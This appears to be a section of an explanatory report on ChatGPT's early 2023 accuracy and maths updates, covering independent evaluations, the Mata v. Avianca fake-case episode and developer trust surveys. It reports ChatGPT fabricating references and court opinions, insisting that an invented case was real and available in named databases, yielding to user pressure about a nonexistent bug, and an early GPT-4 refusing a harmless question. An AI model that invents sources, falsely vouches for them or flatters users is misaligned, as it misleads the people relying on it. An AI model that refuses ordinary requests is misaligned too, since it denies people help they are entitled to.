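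The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) suggested that OpenAI had made the December update by fine-tuning the model on feedback from users, since Sam Altman had announced such fine-tuning on Twitter earlier that month. This is plausible, because OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4. It wrote in GPT-4's system card that it had used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to fabricate less. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the three updates worked this way, and it didn't always explain its methods for GPT-4 either. When someone asked Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, how the company had reduced fabrication, he replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate", as Fortune (2023) reported.

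OpenAI later published the kind of figures that were missing from these notes. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on real use of ChatGPT with web access, shows at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o and 4.8% of those from gpt-5-thinking, a newer model. With similar figures for the first three updates, users could have seen whether each one improved accuracy, and by how much.

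### What journalists and users noticed

Without official figures, people tested the new versions themselves. In Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023), Matt Southern described running prompts from an online list of ChatGPT's failures on the 9 January version. ChatGPT had previously given the wrong number of World Cup wins for Argentina, and it now gave a different wrong number. The right answer was two, since the model had no information about the 2022 tournament. It also still answered incorrectly when he asked whether Shaquille O'Neal or Yao Ming was taller.

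The update of 30 January got mixed reviews too. ChatGPT still failed the question about the basketball players, although it now gave both men's heights correctly, according to Search Engine Journal (2023). One Twitter user found that it answered 46% to a problem whose correct answer was 44%. Another gave it the calculator section of an SAT maths test and counted only two mistakes.

In the most encouraging report, Search Engine Journal tried a popular trick for getting ChatGPT to abandon a correct answer, which was to tell it that the user's wife disagreed, and found that it no longer worked. If that held more widely, it was an improvement on the version that had agreed with the programmer ncallaway about a nonexistent bug. But one failed attempt doesn't show that nobody could mislead ChatGPT.

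### Why a few prompts can't measure an update

ChatGPT may answer the same question differently each time, because it picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose an update raises the chance of a right answer to some question from 60% to 70%. Someone who asks once before the update and once after it will see an improvement 28% of the time and a decline 18% of the time. In the other 54%, both answers will be right or both wrong, and the update will seem to have done nothing.

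A sample much larger than a journalist's solves this problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, a tester needs to ask each version roughly 350 questions.

Retesting known failures can also make an update look like an improvement when nothing has changed. A question that ChatGPT gets right 60% of the time will join a list of failures if somebody happens to get a wrong answer. The next person to ask it will probably get a right answer, with or without an update. This doesn't affect Southern's results much, since ChatGPT kept failing. They show that the update had not fixed those particular questions, but they don't show how ChatGPT did on others.

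### Why arithmetic was hard for ChatGPT

Mathematics was the only subject OpenAI named in these notes, and it was an obvious weakness. A model can learn the name of a capital city from the many texts that mention it, but most long sums users type in never appeared in its training text, so it has to work them out. Its success depends heavily on the format of the answer.

To multiply 47 by 86, a person might multiply 47 by 80 to get 3,760 and 47 by 6 to get 282, then add the two to get 4,042. If ChatGPT gives only the final answer, it has to start with the "4". Whether that digit should be a 3 or a 4 depends on the whole calculation, because the total only just passes 4,000. The model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token. If it writes out the steps first, it spreads the work over many tokens and can use the 3,760 and 282 already in the text. Each step is also a small,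 familiar calculation.

Writing out the steps helps only if the steps are right. Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023), in *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, reproduce an answer from 24 January to a problem about two whole numbers. One number is three times the other, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. If the smaller number is *y*, then

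*y* + 20 = 3*y* + 6

so 2*y* = 14, and the numbers are 7 and 21. ChatGPT set up the right equations and simplified them correctly, then slipped on the algebra and ended with 14 and 42. Its answer passes the first condition, since 42 is three times 14. It fails the second, because 14 + 20 is 34 and 42 + 6 is 48. The written steps at least let a reader see where it went wrong.

### Word problems before and after 30 January

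Shakarian and colleagues gave ChatGPT 1,000 word problems of this kind three times. In early January, before the maths update, they told it to give only the final answer. In mid-February they repeated this test, then ran it again without that instruction so that ChatGPT could show its work.

| Result, out of 1,000 problems | January, answer only | February, answer only | February, with work |
|---|---|---|---|
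| All values right | 135 | 134 | 513 |
| Some values right | 25 | 26 | 287 |
| No values right | 831 | 830 | 186 |
| Wrongly claimed there was no solution | 9 | 10 | 14 |

The researchers counted the last two rows as failures, so the failure rate was 84% in both answer-only tests and 20% when ChatGPT showed its work. The 20% understates ChatGPT's errors, because it excludes many problems where ChatGPT got only one of the two requested numbers right. It solved just over half of the problems completely.

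The two answer-only columns are almost identical. With samples this size, chance could hide a change of about three percentage points in the share of fully correct answers, but not a much bigger one. So the update seems to have improved answers without steps very little. But the researchers changed the wording of their instruction in February, because the original had begun to produce more erratic behaviour. If the new wording made the problems harder for ChatGPT, it could have cancelled out a real gain.

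A more serious gap is that nobody ran the test in January with ChatGPT showing its work. ChatGPT did this unless told not to, so it was the normal way to use it, and an improvement in mathematics would probably have appeared there. We can't tell from this experiment whether the 51% in February was higher than the January score would have been.

The rise from 13% to 51% between the two February tests is good evidence that writing out steps helped, although the model may also have changed. The researchers used ChatGPT Plus, the new paid plan, for the test with work shown, and believed that it ran the same model. OpenAI had let Plus users choose a faster version called "Turbo" from 9 February and made it their default on 13 February. A version designed for speed seems unlikely to account for such a large rise.

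In all three tests, ChatGPT's failure rate rose almost linearly with the number of additions and subtractions a problem needed. Each extra operation is another chance to make an error like the one above.

### Harder mathematics

Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) made the best independent comparison of the two January versions in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*. They put 709 prompts to the versions of 9 and 30 January. The prompts included exercises from graduate textbooks, olympiad problems, integrals, proofs with missing steps and requests for definitions. Researchers with at least a master's degree in mathematics graded every answer from 1 to 5. They gave 1 to an answer that missed the point of the question, 2 to an answer that showed understanding of the question but was entirely wrong, and 5 to a perfect answer.

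The average grade was 3.20 for the first version and 3.29 for the second. Frieder and colleagues set the pass mark at 3.5, so both versions failed. If we treat the two sets of grades as independent samples, the true change could be anywhere from a drop of 0.04 to a rise of 0.22. Comparing the grades prompt by prompt would probably narrow this range, since both versions answered the same prompts, but the gain was small at best either way. The grading also involved some judgement, and a second person checked only a few answers from each dataset.

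Scores on individual prompts changed more than the averages show. On a smaller set of 170 prompts, the two versions earned about the same number of 4s, but fewer than half of these were on the same prompts. Someone who tried a handful of these prompts could have concluded that ChatGPT had improved greatly or got much worse. Some of the changes must have come from ordinary variation between runs, but the researchers graded only one answer per prompt from each version, so they couldn't separate this variation from the effect of the update.

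Frieder and colleagues report that the 9 January version sometimes did complicated algebra with ease and then failed at simple arithmetic. For the integral of *x*²/2, it gave *x*³/3 instead of *x*³/6. It scored best, averaging 4.30, at naming a mathematical object from a description, which is much closer to recalling a fact than to calculating.

They also tested whether ChatGPT would do better on olympiad problems if the prompt told it to work step by step or stated the task more explicitly. With these prompts, it made fewer wrong statements and miscalculations but more errors of logic. The average grade rose only slightly, since writing out steps makes calculation easier but doesn't supply the idea that an olympiad problem needs.

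### OpenAI's own comparison

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the only results OpenAI published for successive versions of ChatGPT. A bar chart shows how three versions scored on questions designed to provoke false answers, in nine categories that include history, science, maths and code.

The chart is hard to use for dating any improvement. OpenAI labelled the versions v2, v3 and v4 without giving their release dates, and it printed no values on the bars. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which releases these were, but v1 may have been the launch version and the other three the updates of 15 December, 9 January and 30 January, which would fit the numbering. Even then, the chart can't show what the December update changed, because it leaves out the launch version.

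GPT-4's 19-point lead over the last of these versions does allow a rough estimate of that version's score. OpenAI described what appears to be the same result as a 40% higher score in its launch announcement for GPT-4. If 19 points is 40% of the older model's score, that score was about 48% (19/0.40), and GPT-4's was about 67%. So even after the updates, ChatGPT gave unsatisfactory answers to about half of these questions. The questions were deliberately hard, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary use.

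The choice of questions may also have favoured the later models. According to the system card, OpenAI built its test of false answers from real-world data that had already been flagged as not factual. If much of this data came from early versions of ChatGPT, those versions would score badly because they were being tested on their own mistakes. A later version would then look better even if it made just as many mistakes on other questions.

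### Did fewer refusals mean more false answers?

The December update and the two in January could have worked against each other, since a model that declines less often has more chances to be wrong. That depends on which refusals OpenAI removed, which it didn't specify. Some refusals have nothing to do with knowledge. For example, an early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes because smoking is harmful. OpenAI could remove refusals like that one without adding fabrications.

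The effect is different if ChatGPT declined because it lacked the answer. Suppose it had been declining ten questions that it would have got right half the time. Once it answers them all, users get five more correct answers and five more false ones. OpenAI could then have measured a higher share of questions answered correctly and honestly called this better factuality, even though users saw more falsehoods. The January updates may have more than made up for this, but "factuality" is too vague for us to tell.

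Frieder and colleagues write that the January versions of ChatGPT almost never expressed uncertainty, even when they were completely wrong. They once asked whether two versions of a mathematical statement were equivalent, and ChatGPT simply replied that they were. Codex, an older OpenAI model, answered, "I think they are equivalent, but I am not sure." They didn't test the launch version, so their results can't show whether ChatGPT had become more confident since November.

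To settle the matter, someone would have had to ask the launch version and its successors the same few hundred questions, and count right answers, false answers and refusals separately. The first update came after 15 days, which left little time to test the launch version. ChatGPT also had no official interface for programs, so researchers had to copy answers by hand or rely on unofficial software. In its notes, OpenAI doesn't mention letting users choose between versions until February, and then only for paying customers.

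The evidence for better factuality outside mathematics therefore consists of OpenAI's own statements and an undated chart. The updates didn't solve the problem of invented references, since GPT-3.5 still made up more than half of the references it gave in Walters and Wilder's April 2023 test.

### Later gains in mathematics

GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT's mathematics far more than the January update had. It averaged 4.15 on a set of 170 prompts that Frieder and colleagues had selected so that ChatGPT's grades on it matched those on the full collection. GPT-4 gave perfect answers to 70% of the mathematics competition problems in the smaller set, compared with 29% of those in the full collection for the 9 January version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 still made mistakes in calculations that looked simple.

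OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a way to avoid doing arithmetic token by token. From July 2023, paying users could turn on code interpreter, a tool that lets ChatGPT write and run a short program. The program calculates sums such as 47 × 86 exactly, although the model still has to work out which calculation the question requires. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that can put a working calculator inside its reply.

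## Did users learn to distrust ChatGPT?

ChatGPT still invented sources after the updates of early 2023, so users had to guard against them. Someone can know that ChatGPT fabricates, tell a pollster that they distrust it, and still copy its answer into a document without checking. News coverage shows roughly when people learned of the problem, and surveys show how many said they distrusted AI tools. It is harder to find out whether people checked ChatGPT's answers, because few keep a record of what they look up.

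### How people found out

Some librarians learned about fabricated references when people asked for the papers. In *When Chat GPT Falters*, a blog post from about March 2023, the librarian 8bitlibrarian recounts a chat with a student who wanted two articles on environmental injustice and activism. One was supposedly by the researcher Matthew Nisbet and a colleague, on whether local television news changes attitudes to environmental risks. The librarian searched the university's search tool, Google Scholar and Google, then checked Nisbet's CV and the journal issue in the reference, but couldn't find the article. The student mentioned ChatGPT only when the librarian asked where the reference came from.

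The student had already searched for the articles, found nothing, and assumed that the library didn't have them. The librarian estimated that the search would have gone on for another 10 to 15 minutes if the student had named a professor as the source.

AskAway, a library chat service, received a similar request for a 2009 paper called *The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework*. According to AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, the author was a real scholar, and the journal, volume and issue all existed, but the paper did not. In June 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article that also turned out to be invented. Schneider's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023) describes the case.

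Librarians began to warn people about ChatGPT's citations. On 9 March, the Duke University librarians Rozear and Park (2023) told readers of *ChatGPT and Fake Citations*, in capital letters, not to ask ChatGPT for a list of sources. They recommended asking it for search terms and database names, then searching those databases. When they tried this for AI literacy, it suggested JSTOR, Web of Science and other real databases. The advice was sensible because there are only a few major databases, and texts mention them far more often than most papers. One reader commented that all 20 patents and articles ChatGPT had given them were fictitious. In *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, Hicks reported that Rozear later called such a reference "a word salad of a citation" and said that librarians had never really seen this in any other tool.

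Journalists had the same experience that spring. A researcher emailed a reporter at The Guardian about an article the reporter had supposedly written a few years earlier, which the researcher couldn't find on the newspaper's website. ChatGPT had made it up. *ChatGPT is making up fake Guardian articles*, by Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, lists the explanations that first came to mind, such as a changed headline or the paper withdrawing the article because of a mistake or a legal threat. Moran said that even the reporter had found the article believable, according to InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"*. A newspaper can't easily prove that it never published an article, and Moran found invented sources especially troubling for news organisations, as Futurism's *Newspaper alarmed ChatGPT references article never published* reported.

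These stories mostly reached people who already followed libraries, the media or technology. The New York Times put the problem on its front page when it covered a lawsuit about a knee injury.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca moved the case to a federal court. In January 2023 it asked the judge to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. He had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and had no right to appear in the federal court. His colleague Peter LoDuca therefore signed the papers while Schwartz did the research and writing. Judge Kevin Castel describes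 what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases through its legal database, Fastcase. He had never used ChatGPT but had heard about it from his family and the press, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, then said that a bankruptcy does pause the limit, citing no cases. Schwartz asked for case law "in support", then for specific holdings, then for more cases. Each request was worded as if supporting cases existed. ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts, and Schwartz quoted from them without having the full text of any of the decisions.

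LoDuca filed the document on 1 March, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had reviewed it for style but had not read any of the cases. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither of them withdrew the filing.

Schwartz also looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before or after the 1 March filing. He told the court that when he read Avianca's reply, he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

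Castel searched for the cases but could not find several of them, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies of nine. LoDuca got a week's extension by lying that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April LoDuca filed text for eight of the nine decisions in an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It warned that the texts might be incomplete and attributed them to an unnamed "online database". When Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for the court's opinion in *Varghese*, its reply had begun "Certainly!", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

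Like fabricated academic references, the fake opinions mixed real and invented details. *Varghese* listed three real judges, one of whom sat on a different appeals court, and its docket number belonged to another case. It began as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then became a claim by Anish Varghese, whose overbooked flight had left without him. It also cited several decisions that didn't exist. Another opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as a precedent.

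On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him. On 25 May Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. The two lawyers and their firm eventually acknowledged that six of the cases were made up.

### "Is Varghese a real case"

Schwartz submitted phone screenshots along with his admission. He had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases it had provided were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Other users had instead received apologies.

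Schwartz's May affidavit implied that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him into filing the cases. But in a declaration on 6 June he said that he had not asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real until after the order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake. By this account, the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was responding "without regard for the truth", and it came too late to influence either filing. Castel did not decide which version was right, but he treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

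Schwartz had also said that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. At the hearing on 8 June he conceded that ChatGPT had been his research, not a supplement to it. He had confirmed only two of its cases on Fastcase. Finding those two may have made the others look more trustworthy, though he didn't say so.

On 22 June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions, but he didn't demand an apology because he thought a forced one would be insincere. He took into account the publicity they had already suffered and the AI training their firm had arranged. Above the Law, a legal news site, said the outcome could have been much worse. The court also dismissed Mata's claim.

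Castel punished the lawyers for failing to check ChatGPT's output and then misleading the court. He did not ban ChatGPT from legal work, and he wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He also wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply in March or his own orders in April.

The case does show how little some educated people knew about ChatGPT's fabrications. Schwartz submitted the invented cases on 1 March, three months after the launch, when ChatGPT was already famous. Castel doubted his claim that he still couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing cases in late April, by which time two searches besides his own had failed to find them. The claim is easier to believe for 1 March, because a lawyer who suspected that ChatGPT might have invented the six cases would have had little to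 gain from giving their names and numbers to an opponent who was certain to look them up.

### What people told surveys

Stack Overflow surveys tens of thousands of programmers each year, and in 2023 it began asking those who used AI tools, or planned to, how much they trusted the accuracy of the output. *Hype or not* (2023), which Stack Overflow published nine days before Castel's ruling, reported that 3% highly trusted it, 39% somewhat trusted it, and 6% highly distrusted it. Wright reported in *Developers* (2023) that a total of 27% distrusted it somewhat or highly, and 31% neither trusted nor distrusted it. Far more of these programmers trusted the output than distrusted it that spring, even though they were better placed than most people to notice errors.

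Use and distrust both rose over the next two years. In the table, the figures for use come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), those for trust in 2024 and 2025 from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, and those for distrust from TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*.

| Survey | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
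|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% |

Stack Overflow also published a lower trust figure of 29% for 2025, down from 40% in previous years, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The exact level is therefore uncertain, but trust fell by about ten percentage points in both versions.

This pattern makes sense, because a programmer who can test code in a minute can benefit from a tool that is often wrong, as the Rust learner on Hacker News did in 2022. The fall in trust is more surprising, because coding models were getting much better at the time. Programmers may have trusted the early tools too much and then learned from experience. ADTmag reports that their most common complaint in 2025 was about "almost right" answers, which people discover by using a tool. Programmers may also have given better tools harder work,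 and so seen as many failures as before.

Or the average may have fallen without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40 enthusiastic programmers use AI tools and 20 of them trust the output. Then 40 reluctant colleagues start using the tools because their employer expects it, and only six trust the output. Trust among users has dropped from 50% to about 33%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Stack Overflow's published totals can't rule this out because they don't follow the same people from year to year.

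Stack Overflow changed its question about trust for the latest edition, published in October 2026. The new question, which 14,304 people answered, asked how far they trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work, rather than asking about accuracy, and it offered a new set of answers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", though the 31% came from the earlier question.

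| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it". The most popular of these was for people who rely only on what they can verify. Such a person isn't placing much trust in the tool, so somebody who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 could easily have chosen that answer in 2026. The two answers that mention trusting it for many tasks total 23%. The two years' questions are too different to show whether trust went up or down. A better comparison is the share of programmers with a favourable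 view of AI tools, which fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose to 62% in 2026.

The new answers are also more useful than the old ones because they show when people trust the output. Nearly half of the respondents said their trust depended on being able to check it, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended in December 2022. Only one in 15 would rely on AI for important decisions at work.

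Programmers are unusual, so these surveys don't show what ChatGPT's wider audience thought. Quinnipiac University phoned 1,397 randomly selected American adults for a 2026 poll. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 51% used AI tools for research, up from 37% in April 2025, and that 20% used them for medical advice. Only 21% trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always, while 76% trusted it only sometimes or hardly ever. Despite the headline, both trust figures were virtually unchanged from the year before. The growth in research use was well outside the poll's margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so more Americans were using AI for research even though most trusted it only sometimes at best.

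### Did people check?

Sonar, a company that sells code-review software, asked programmers directly about checking AI-generated code. In its survey, published in January 2026, 96% said they didn't fully trust such code to work correctly. According to TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*, 48% said they *always* check it before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history). The other 52% include people who check most of the time, so ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* overstates the result when its headline says that nearly half of developers don't check. Of all respondents, 59% said they put moderate or substantial effort into checking.

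Sonar has an interest in making unchecked code look dangerous, but people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true share who always check may be below 48%. The answers also suggest why some respondents skip the check, since 38% said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's and 61% agreed that it often looks correct but isn't.

Checking every answer isn't always sensible. If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and checking it takes 10 minutes, then even if the check would catch any mistake, it is worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than 200 minutes (10/0.05). A quick script that tidies up some files might not be worth checking, but a court filing obviously is, and looking up a case by its number takes only a minute or two. Distrust is useful if it leads people to check the answers that matter, and a survey about checking in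 general can't show whether it does.

People can also act on their distrust by choosing what to use AI for. Programmers who developed with AI mostly used it to write code in areas they knew well (67%) and to find bugs (61%), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair software that customers were already using, where a mistake does more damage. This pattern could reflect caution, but company rules or weaker tools could also explain it. By contrast, many of ChatGPT's first users asked it about subjects they didn't know.

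In the same survey, 16% also said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before. 93% considered it at least somewhat important for an AI tool to name its sources. Naming sources helps only if people open them, because the tool can get those wrong too, as ChatGPT did when it told Schwartz where to find the nonexistent *Varghese* case.

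### Searching and finding nothing

The student, The Guardian's correspondent and Schwartz each searched for the source, found nothing and thought of an explanation other than fabrication, such as a gap in the library's collection, a changed headline or an unpublished opinion. To catch a fabrication, users had to check the source and also recognize that finding nothing could mean ChatGPT had invented it.

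Their explanations would have been reasonable a year earlier. 8bitlibrarian writes that librarians used to put such requests down to simple mistakes, like a wrong date or a misspelled name. Nonexistent papers turned up occasionally. Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* mentions a professor who found in 2017 that at least 400 papers cited a work that was just filler text. But such cases were rare enough for a librarian to ignore the possibility at first.

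A hypothetical example shows how much ChatGPT changed this. Suppose a search misses 5% of real works, and one in 1,000 references from ordinary sources is invented. Out of 1,000 such references, the search will fail for about 50 real works and one invented one. A failed search then means only a 2% chance that the work doesn't exist, so it makes sense to keep looking. Now suppose half of the references are invented, which is close to the rate Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5. Out of 1,000, the search will fail for 25 real works and all 500 invented ones, so a failed search means a 95% chance that the work doesn't exist.

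The search is equally good in both cases, but to interpret an empty result, the person needs to know that the reference came from ChatGPT and that ChatGPT invents references. Schwartz didn't know that ChatGPT invents references, so he treated his failed search as most lawyers would have treated one before 2022. The main benefit of the publicity in the spring of 2023 was probably that it gave people who did search a better idea of what an empty result meant, though it couldn't make people search.

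The publicity couldn't help people who didn't know that a text came from a chatbot. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and believed his work was reliable. When Castel read the April affidavit, he saw only a reference to an online database. Visitors to Stack Overflow had been in the same position when they read an answer pasted from a chatbot.

Even people who know that particular sources are fake can cite them by mistake. The lawyers representing Schwartz and his firm included three of the fake cases in the list of sources in the first version of their brief against sanctions. They caught and corrected the mistake. Castel called it innocent, but used it to show how easily fake opinions can spread once they are in a court's records.

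The programmers in the small Purdue experiment missed many errors even though they were looking for them. But they were judging code, which is harder than catching an invented source. To do that, a user only has to search for the source and be willing to believe the result.

Nearly two years after the ruling in *Mata*, prominent publications were still failing to do this. Gizmodo describes a summer reading list that a freelance writer had generated for the Chicago Sun-Times, in which ten of the 15 books didn't exist. In May 2025 a US government commission on health, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report with at least seven references to works that didn't exist. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found them a week later by going through all the citations. Librarians were still getting requests for invented works, and Gizmodo's title suggests that some people suspected them of hiding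 the books. Widespread knowledge of the problem wasn't enough to prevent these errors, though such cases can't show how often people check, since nobody reports on errors that were corrected before publication.

### What warnings could do

OpenAI had warned users at the launch that ChatGPT might occasionally give incorrect information. Schwartz's testimony that he "just never thought it could be made up" suggests why such a warning might achieve little, even with someone who reads it. The phrase "incorrect information" brings to mind a wrong date or a misquoted judge rather than a court opinion, with names, a docket number and several pages of reasoning, in a case that never took place.

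Rozear and Park gave a better warning. They identified the request that causes trouble, described the result as references that sound scholarly and lead nowhere, and told readers what to do instead, which matters because a student with an essay due still needs sources. They blamed the quality of ChatGPT's training data, which is at most part of the cause, but readers could follow the advice anyway. However, readers had to find it first, and a university library's blog has a much smaller audience than ChatGPT.

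OpenAI could have reached every user, but its launch pop-ups didn't mention the need to check answers or the model's confident tone. Its help pages now cover both, but people have to look for them, and those who have never suspected a problem have little reason to.

Even a well-worded general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can lower a user's trust in all of them but can't show which ones to doubt. Suppose a warning convinces a student that half of ChatGPT's references are invented. The student now has reason to check them all, but if there are 20 and the essay is due in the morning, the warning doesn't help them decide which to check first. ChatGPT's tone didn't help either, because it was the same for real and invented references.

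Asking ChatGPT made things worse for Schwartz, because its reply contradicted OpenAI's general warning that the system might be wrong. The reply was that this particular court case existed and could supposedly be found in two databases, which it named. Someone who remembered the warning could still have found the specific answer more persuasive.

Castel relied on a much older safeguard, the federal courts' Rule 11. Under it, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The duty continues for as long as the lawyer keeps defending the document, which is why Schwartz and LoDuca's silence after 15 March counted against them. Unlike a pop-up, the rule carries a penalty, and lawyers can follow it without knowing how ChatGPT works. A lawyer who insisted on reading every opinion in full before citing it would have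 dropped *Varghese* because there was no full opinion to read. Even reading the version LoDuca filed in April would have been enough to reject the case, since Castel thought its opening passages were plainly nonsensical.
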